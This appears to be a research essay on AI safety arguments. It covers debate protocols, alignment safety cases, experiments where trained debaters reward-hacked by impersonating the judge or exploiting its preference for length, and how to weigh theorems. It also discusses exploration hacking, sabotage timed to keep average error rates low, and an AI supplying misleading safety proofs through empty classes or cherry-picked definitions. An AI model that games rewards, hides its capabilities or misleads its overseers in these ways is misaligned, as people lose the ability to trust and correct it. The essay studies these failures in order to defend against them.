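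*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the protocol's guarantees. A true claim must have an argument of manageable depth that ends in statements somebody can check. Bob must respond optimally to the way Alice breaks up claims. And the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

Many good arguments aren't stable. If an honest argument has 1,000 essential steps, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, he gives the conclusion a probability of only 37%. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the protocol gives no answer to questions that depend on unstable arguments, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

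Bob should need at most polynomially more computation than Alice. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the two debaters. An efficient Bob might therefore exist without any efficient way to find him, which is the reachability problem again.

### The premises of a safety case

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues set out what a safety case based on debate would have to show. They imagine a slightly superhuman system doing AI research in a company's closed datacentre, and consider the danger that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

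Their argument uses the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither debater can earn more by changing only its own policy. In a suitable protocol, the debaters give mostly correct answers at every approximate equilibrium. To apply this to a trained system, a developer has to support each of these premises:

| Premise | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| An equilibrium exists for players with realistic computing power | A proof about the protocol |
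| Training has settled down | Little further gain from more training |
| It has settled near a global equilibrium | Results about much simpler games; guarantees about exploration that nobody has yet |
| Answers near equilibrium are mostly true | A proof about the protocol and tests of human judges; nothing yet on stability |
| Answers stay mostly true in deployment | Continued training |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Restrictions on the system and an analysis of possible attacks |

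Theorems about debate address the first premise and part of the fourth. The third premise is the hardest to support, because training may stop at a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change but at least one would gain from a large change. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that debate isn't such a game.

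They also worry about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If he can't reduce her reward much, that is evidence she wasn't holding back. But the test is informative only if Bob isn't holding back either, which is a serious limitation when both debaters are copies of the same model.

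In deployment, debates continue to evaluate the system's answers and actions, and regular retraining corrects any drift. This works if a few errors between updates do little damage. Suppose sabotage requires 10 bad actions in a run of 1,000, and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent that makes errors on purpose could make 10 in one run and none in the next nine, and still average 0.1%. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors in each run as well as a low average.

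*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but work on alignment rarely uses them this way.

### Experiments that train debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Judges became more accurate, but this may be simply because the debaters quoted the stories to them. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the judge has all the information and still can't work out the answer.

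Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed that difference. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who wrote a short critique of her solution. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

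They compared four debate runs with three runs where the judge saw only Alice's solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A single run that rewarded Alice according to the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. But Kenton and colleagues trained debate at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

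The experiment bears on several of the premises:

- To see whether training had settled, the researchers matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the same run. Both players improved at first, and win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training. This suggests a local equilibrium but provides no evidence that it is near a global one.
- Honest debate did not emerge by itself. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Even then, Bob rarely conceded late in training, although his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because he earned reward only when the judge rejected Alice's answer.
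- When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction and her accuracy recovered. This is mildly encouraging about exploration, but a model with its own reason to hold back might behave differently.

Another result counts against the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

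They also describe a concurrent experiment by others, which used a different model and easier problems. Solutions in that experiment became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge. So training with debate can improve the solutions even when it makes the judge's verdicts worse.

Guan and Hou used the prover-estimator protocol itself to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as debaters on reading-comprehension questions, for up to 100 rounds. They report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They argue that a mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient-based training caused this, not just the small scale. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model this small may be unable to break up claims well at any equilibrium. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts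 on the subclaims rather than to win the game.

The judge matters as well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested untrained debaters on code and logic problems with five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on their measure. It made no difference in the other two, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections instead of checking them. Human judges may do better, going by the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

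### If training gets only part of the way

In the prime-counting game, training can favour honesty even when play is imperfect. Suppose the debate takes 30 rounds and Bob, faced with a lie, picks the false half 90% of the time. He must pick correctly in every round to catch the lie, and 0.9^30 is about 0.04, so a lying Alice wins about 96% of her debates. An honest Alice who gets every split right wins all of them. Honesty therefore earns slightly more, and training should favour it if Alice can work out the correct counts.

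This small advantage can disappear if the judge makes mistakes. If true answers are harder to follow and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of them, honesty wins 90% of the time while lying still wins 96%, so training favours lying. But if Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, lying wins only 26% of the time, and training favours honesty even with the same judge. In this example, honesty becomes the better strategy once Bob picks correctly about 93% of the time, so partial training helps if it gets him above that level but can do harm if it doesn't.

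A similar calculation shows how useful a theorem about approximate equilibria can be. Suppose Alice could gain at most 0.01 in average reward by changing her policy, and each wrong answer earns her at least 0.5 less than the best available answer. Then at most 2% of her answers can be wrong, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If obfuscated arguments reduce that difference to 0.02, up to half her answers can be wrong.

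To use such a bound, developers would have to know how much Alice could gain from any change of policy, including changes that training never tried. Kenton and colleagues' comparison with nearby opponents doesn't measure this. Their 45% result is direct evidence that training with a critic helped on those mathematics problems. The debate theorems don't imply that result, because the experiment's game had only one critique and a judge that read the whole solution. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict whether the improvement would continue with a stronger model or a harder task.

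## How much should each kind of result count?

The theorems about debate were a poor guide to what happened when people trained debaters, but the theorem about single threshold units settles its question without experiments. Researchers who have considered such theorems in general disagree about how much weight to give them, and they disagree most about impossibility theorems.

### Warnings and reasons to stop

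Brcic and Yampolskiy give great weight to impossibility theorems. They want AI safety research to start from the hypothesised limits of AI and work back to current technology, and they believe using theorems about those limits is the most prudent approach to long-term research. They treat the theorems as warnings. A theorem may rule out a complete guarantee of safety, but they think probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They leave open how high the probability has to be.

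Brcic and Yampolskiy concede that some of the theorems they collected are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. One example is an argument that people cannot keep perfect control of a superior intelligence. They explain that it covers only explicit control, where the agent takes orders literally, and that it relies on self-referential cases, such as the order "disobey this order", which no agent can carry out. They add that the same proof rules out perfect control over a human being, and even perfect self-control. A limit that also applies to people's control over themselves gives no special reason to worry about AI. They also mark several entries in their table of results as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people make it a target.

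*A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys proofs about computers or programs that have to cooperate although each sees only part of what is happening. Lynch says the most obvious use of such a proof is to show people when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm. But she thinks most developers will keep trying even after somebody has proved their goal impossible, and not necessarily out of obstinacy, since they may accept a system that works with high probability. The theorem then makes them clarify what they claim the system does. Several algorithms that make random choices came out of attempts to get around limits on algorithms that don't.

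Lynch also gives a reason to take both possibility and impossibility theorems seriously. Her intuitions about how an open question would turn out were wrong about half the time. In one problem she worked on, n processes had to take turns using a resource while communicating only through a single shared variable, and every process that asked for the resource had to get it eventually. She and her colleagues tried to prove that the variable needs about n possible values, since with fewer values the processes couldn't all record their presence uniquely. Instead, they refuted the conjecture by finding an impractical algorithm that needs only about n/2 values, or about 50 for 100 processes. They found it by examining why each attempted impossibility proof had failed, which showed them what features a working algorithm would need.

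### Why Bell and Laudisa distrust no-go theorems

John Bell learned to distrust impossibility proofs from experience. He learned of von Neumann's proof against hidden variables from a book by Max Born and put the question out of his mind. Then in 1952 he read Bohm's papers and, as he wrote, "saw the impossible done". In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982), he complained that physicists had gone on producing impossibility proofs for decades afterwards. He examined three of them and found that none ruled out Bohm's theory.

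The most recent of the three, by Jost, concerned unstable atomic nuclei. Jost argued that if hidden facts settled in advance when each nucleus would decay, then nuclei of the same kind wouldn't really be identical, and large numbers of them couldn't show the statistics that physicists observe for identical particles. Bell replied that in Bohm's theory the hidden facts are simply the positions of the protons and neutrons inside the nucleus, and the theory reproduces the usual statistics anyway. (The existing version of the theory couldn't handle one type of decay, beta decay, but it had no difficulty with the others he considered.)

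Bell ended by wishing inspiration to those who suspect that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination". That is too harsh as a general judgement, and he didn't quite hold it himself. A paragraph earlier he had made an exception for proofs about local causality, such as his own 1964 theorem, because Bohm's theory is not a counterexample to them. His advice to test general reasoning against simple models is more useful. A physicist who had tried von Neumann's assumption on a single electron would have found the mistake quickly.

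Laudisa, in *Against the ‘No-Go’ Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, makes a similar complaint about more recent theorems. In one of these, Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner conclude that no extension of quantum theory can predict measurements better than quantum theory does. They tried to cover any additional information that a better theory might supply, but they assumed that people can access this information at any time and that it doesn't depend on where or when somebody observes it. Bohm's theory adds the positions of particles, which are only partly accessible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Bohm's theory, which Laudisa considers the only serious candidate for a more informative version of quantum mechanics.

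Laudisa criticizes these theorems for the generality of their models, which their supporters consider a strength. He wants physicists to specify what a proposed theory says the world contains before they ask what such a theory can't do. Oldofredi agrees with him on this point of method in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2018).

Generality is a weak objection to a theorem, since weaker assumptions let it cover more cases. A better objection is that these theorems look general but don't cover the theories people actually propose. For AI, one can check this by listing the systems that companies use or plan to build and comparing each one with the theorem's assumptions. If none of the important systems meet those assumptions, the theorem deserves little weight, however many other systems it covers.

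### Can a single possible case teach anything?

Philosophers of economics have had a similar argument about possibility. Many economic models describe imaginary worlds that nobody has compared with data. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a standard example. Agents of two kinds live on a board, and each one moves if the mix of its neighbours doesn't suit it. Every move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods, which may lead other agents to move. Pancs and Vriend (2003) describe how an integrated city in this model can become rather segregated although no agent prefers that, and they show that segregation occurs even if every agent strictly prefers perfect integration.

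Some philosophers hold that people can learn from such a model even if it doesn't resemble any real city. They define learning as a justified change of confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Someone who was sure that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice should be less sure after seeing the model. Writers on "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could have happened, whether or not it did, make a similar case.

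Critics reply that the model's behaviour can't justify any change of confidence about real cities unless its similarity to them has been established. The belief that segregation requires prejudice is about people, so coins on a checkerboard aren't a counterexample to it. One has to add the judgement that people might plausibly behave like the coins, and that judgement needs its own support. Even then, the model establishes only that mild preferences could produce segregation, not that they did in any particular city.

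This reply is persuasive for beliefs about cities, but much less so for beliefs about models or machines. If someone claims that nothing can behave intelligently without a special non-mechanical ingredient, any machine that behaves intelligently refutes the claim, whether or not it resembles a brain. Similarly, if someone claims that no transformer of a certain design computes parity, one transformer of that design that does so refutes the claim. But a claim that no useful AI agent will stay neutral about being shut down is usually about powerful agents in the real world. An agent that collects coins in a small grid counts against that claim only if one thinks powerful agents would behave similarly.

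A counterexample also changes people's minds only if they believed the claim it refutes. Few people today doubt that some large network can approximate a given continuous function, so the universal approximation theorem now does little to change anyone's mind.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can bring these considerations together. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities in it and the numbers below are invented. Suppose engineers are about to train a system and hope that it will have some property. Four numbers describe what an observer believes:

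- m is the probability that the system will belong to the theorem's class.
- e is the probability that some member of the class has the property.
- r is the probability that training reaches a member with the property, if there is one.
- q is the probability of success if the system is outside the class.

The probability of success is then

m × e × r + (1 − m) × q

With m = 0.8, e = 0.5, r = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the part inside the class contributes 0.04 and the part outside contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.05.

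A possibility theorem changes e to 1, which raises the probability of success by m × r × (1 − e). An impossibility theorem changes e to 0, which lowers it by m × r × e. With these numbers, both changes are 4 percentage points, so the probability goes from 5% to 9% after a possibility theorem or to 1% after an impossibility theorem.

| What differs from the example | Before any theorem | After a possibility theorem | After an impossibility theorem |
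|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Training is reliable (r = 0.9) | 37% | 73% | 1% |
| Training almost never succeeds (r = 0.001) | 1.04% | 1.08% | 1% |
| The system is probably outside the class (m = 0.1) | 5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| A good member almost certainly exists (e = 0.95) | 8.6% | 9% | 1% |
| A good member almost certainly doesn't exist (e = 0.05) | 1.4% | 9% | 1% |

Changing m or r scales both effects by the same factor. When m falls from 0.8 to 0.1, for instance, both effects shrink from 4 percentage points to half a point. Bell and Laudisa complain that m was close to zero for the theories that mattered. When training almost never succeeds, neither theorem makes a noticeable difference, because the system would fail in nearly every case anyway.

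The ratio of the possibility theorem's effect to the impossibility theorem's effect is (1 − e)/e, so the more surprising result has the larger effect. If e is 0.95, the impossibility theorem moves the estimate 19 times as far as the possibility theorem does, and if e is 0.05, the ratio is reversed. Bohm's theory should have had a large effect on anyone who had accepted von Neumann's proof, because a working example had seemed impossible to them.

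So neither kind of theorem inherently counts for more. The calculation also shows that nobody can expect settling a question to make success look less likely. In the original example, the two theorems are equally probable beforehand, so the expected estimate after the result is the average of 9% and 1%, which is the observer's current estimate of 5%. Someone who is certain that the theorem will be bad news should lower their estimate now.

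Lynch's record with her own intuitions can help us choose e. If an expert's guesses about open questions are no better than a coin toss, e should stay near 0.5 even when the answer feels obvious, and the two results should count about equally. But this is one person's estimate about one field, and some questions are easier to guess than others.

### What each theorem leaves to find out

The symmetry disappears when somebody learns more about the system. Suppose an engineer examines the design in the original example and confirms that it belongs to the class, so m becomes 1. After an impossibility theorem, the probability of success falls from 1% to zero. After a possibility theorem, it rises from 9% to 10%, the value of r, and more evidence of membership can't change it. If the engineer finds instead that the system is outside the class, the probability is 5% whichever theorem is true.

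The two theorems therefore make different questions worth studying. After the possibility theorem, success inside the class still depends on r, so training is the most useful thing to study. If better training methods double r from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of success rises from 9% to 17%. After the impossibility theorem, doubling r leaves the probability of success at 1%. That 1% comes entirely from the chance that the system is outside the class, so it can increase only if the system is more likely to be outside or more likely to succeed there.

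This matters when a decision requires high confidence. Suppose a company will release a system only if it is 99% sure that the system has some safety property. An impossibility theorem with a confirmed membership premise is enough to rule out release. A possibility theorem with the same premise does not justify release unless r is also at least 0.99, and no example in the previous sections came close to that for a task anyone would pay for. Once the system exists, though, the company can test the trained network instead of forecasting what training will produce, and good tests can make the possibility theorem irrelevant.

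The same formula works for harms if "success" means an attacker finds an input that makes the system misbehave. Then r describes the attacker's search instead of training. It may be 0.9 for a determined attacker with access to the system, as in the table's second row, and practically zero if the damaging input is as hard to guess as a long random password.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation uses only the fact that a member with the property exists, but a proof usually gives more information. If it describes the member in enough detail to suggest a better training method, r might rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which would raise the probability of success from 9% to 25%. If engineers can install the member directly, r is 1 and the probability is 81%.

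A proof can also lower r. Suppose the constructed member looks nothing like what training produces, and the slightest change to its parameters ruins it, as happened with parity. An observer who had hoped for an easier solution might reduce r to 0.001, which lowers the probability of success from 5% before the theorem to 1.08%. So a possibility theorem can make someone more pessimistic. In this calculation, it does so whenever the new r is less than e times the old r, which here means less than 0.05.

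Theorems also change what people work on, but the calculation treats m and q as fixed. In the original example, an impossibility theorem leaves a 1% probability of success because the system is probably in the class. If the engineers respond by choosing another design that reduces m to 0.1, the probability rises to 4.5%. If their work on alternatives also doubles q to 0.1, it reaches 9%, the same as after a possibility theorem. If they abandon the goal instead, the probability falls to zero, including for systems the theorem doesn't cover. Bell's experience shows that a respected proof can lead a very able person to do this.

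A possibility theorem can also misdirect effort by keeping people in a class where a solution exists but training almost never finds it. If r is 0.001, staying in the class gives about a 1% chance of success, while leaving it would give 5%.

Another simplification is that a system is either in the class or outside it. Real systems often satisfy a theorem's assumptions only approximately, and how much this matters depends on the theorem. In Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination, a small amount of miscalibration lowers the bound by the same amount, so a nearly calibrated model still hallucinates nearly as much. In other theorems, a tiny change can change the conclusion. For example, a transformer's confidence on parity can stay high on long strings if one constant in its layer normalisation is zero, but not if that constant is merely very small. For an impossibility theorem, someone who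 doubts that systems nearly in the class fail completely could give them, say, a 3% chance of success, which would raise the total from 1% to 3.4%.

Even an assumption that looks like a technicality may be essential. Lynch describes a theorem she proved with two colleagues about sending messages reliably over a channel that can lose packets of data. Each packet carries one of a finite set of labels. In the proof, the channel delays some packets while the messages still get through. It later delivers the delayed packets, and the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on how many packets a message needs when everything goes well. Lynch doubted that a network designer would have realised the theorem needed this limit, and she and her colleagues didn't think it did either. They were trying to prove the theorem without the limit when other researchers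 found an algorithm that works if there is none.

That algorithm needs more and more packets for each later message, so the network keeps getting slower. The calculation would count it as a success outside the class, but no one would want to use it. A single number q is therefore a poor description of what lies outside the class, because it matters whether the alternatives are acceptable as well as whether they exist.

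The choice of property causes a similar problem. If people need only a weaker property than the one a theorem rules out, as the hospital in the earlier example did, setting e to zero would be a mistake, because e for the weaker property may be close to 1. Brcic and Yampolskiy left open how much would be enough, and people have to answer that question before they can use the formula.

### When an AI supplies the theorem

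Until now, people assessing a theorem could assume that whoever stated it was trying to capture something important. That assumption becomes doubtful if an AI system supplies the theorem as evidence about itself or another system, and chooses the class and the property as well as the proof. Suppose the AI offers a theorem that every network in class C is safe. This has the same logical form as an impossibility result, since it means that no network in C is unsafe.

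Errors in the proof may be the smallest concern. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, even in proofs far too long for anyone to read. If the proof passes, the theorem is almost certainly true as stated. But the program doesn't check whether "safe" means what a reader would expect, or whether C contains the network somebody wants to use.

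Even honest researchers find it hard to state a problem well. Lynch warns that a statement can easily be too strong or too weak. It is too strong if it requires a system to keep granting a shared resource but doesn't require users to return it, because one user could keep the resource forever and no system could comply. It is too weak if it lets the system prevent users from making requests, because a useless system could comply by preventing all of them. Lynch says a good statement usually takes several rounds of work. A supplier that wants a particular conclusion has no reason to do that work and may benefit from a badly chosen statement.

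The easiest trick is to prove a theorem about a class that contains no networks. For example, no network can have an output that is always both above 1 and below 0, so the statement "every network with such an output is safe" is true, and a proof assistant will accept a proof of it. It will also accept a proof that every such network is unsafe. A supplier could make the contradiction less obvious by spreading it over fifty technical assumptions.

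A supplier can also try many statements and present the one that works. Suppose it has 20 definitions of safety to choose from, and each independently has an even chance of leading to a favourable theorem. The chance of at least one favourable theorem is then more than 99.9999%, so learning that the supplier has one gives the reader almost no information. The theorem is still true and its content may be informative, but the reader has to find out what that content is.

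If a theorem proves that every member of C is safe, the system is safe with probability at least m, the probability that it belongs to C. That probability might be 0.8 if an independent auditor chose C to describe the systems in use, but 0.1 if the supplier chose C because it made the proof easy. In the second case, the same machine-checked proof would be much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

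A buyer can prevent the AI from choosing among definitions by writing the statement first and asking the AI to prove either it or its negation. The AI could still withhold an unfavourable proof, so if it normally settles questions of similar difficulty, the buyer should treat the lack of a proof as a bad sign.

The buyer can also ask for a machine-checked proof that the network's actual weights satisfy every assumption the theorem makes about the network. This proof shows that the class isn't empty. It also makes m nearly 1, provided the network in use has those weights. It can't cover assumptions about the outside world, such as which inputs people will send.

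Somebody still has to read the definition of the property, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Following Bell's advice about simple models, the buyer can try the definition on a few small systems whose behaviour everyone understands, such as one that gives the same dangerous answer to every question. If the definition counts that system as safe, the buyer can reject the theorem without reading the proof.
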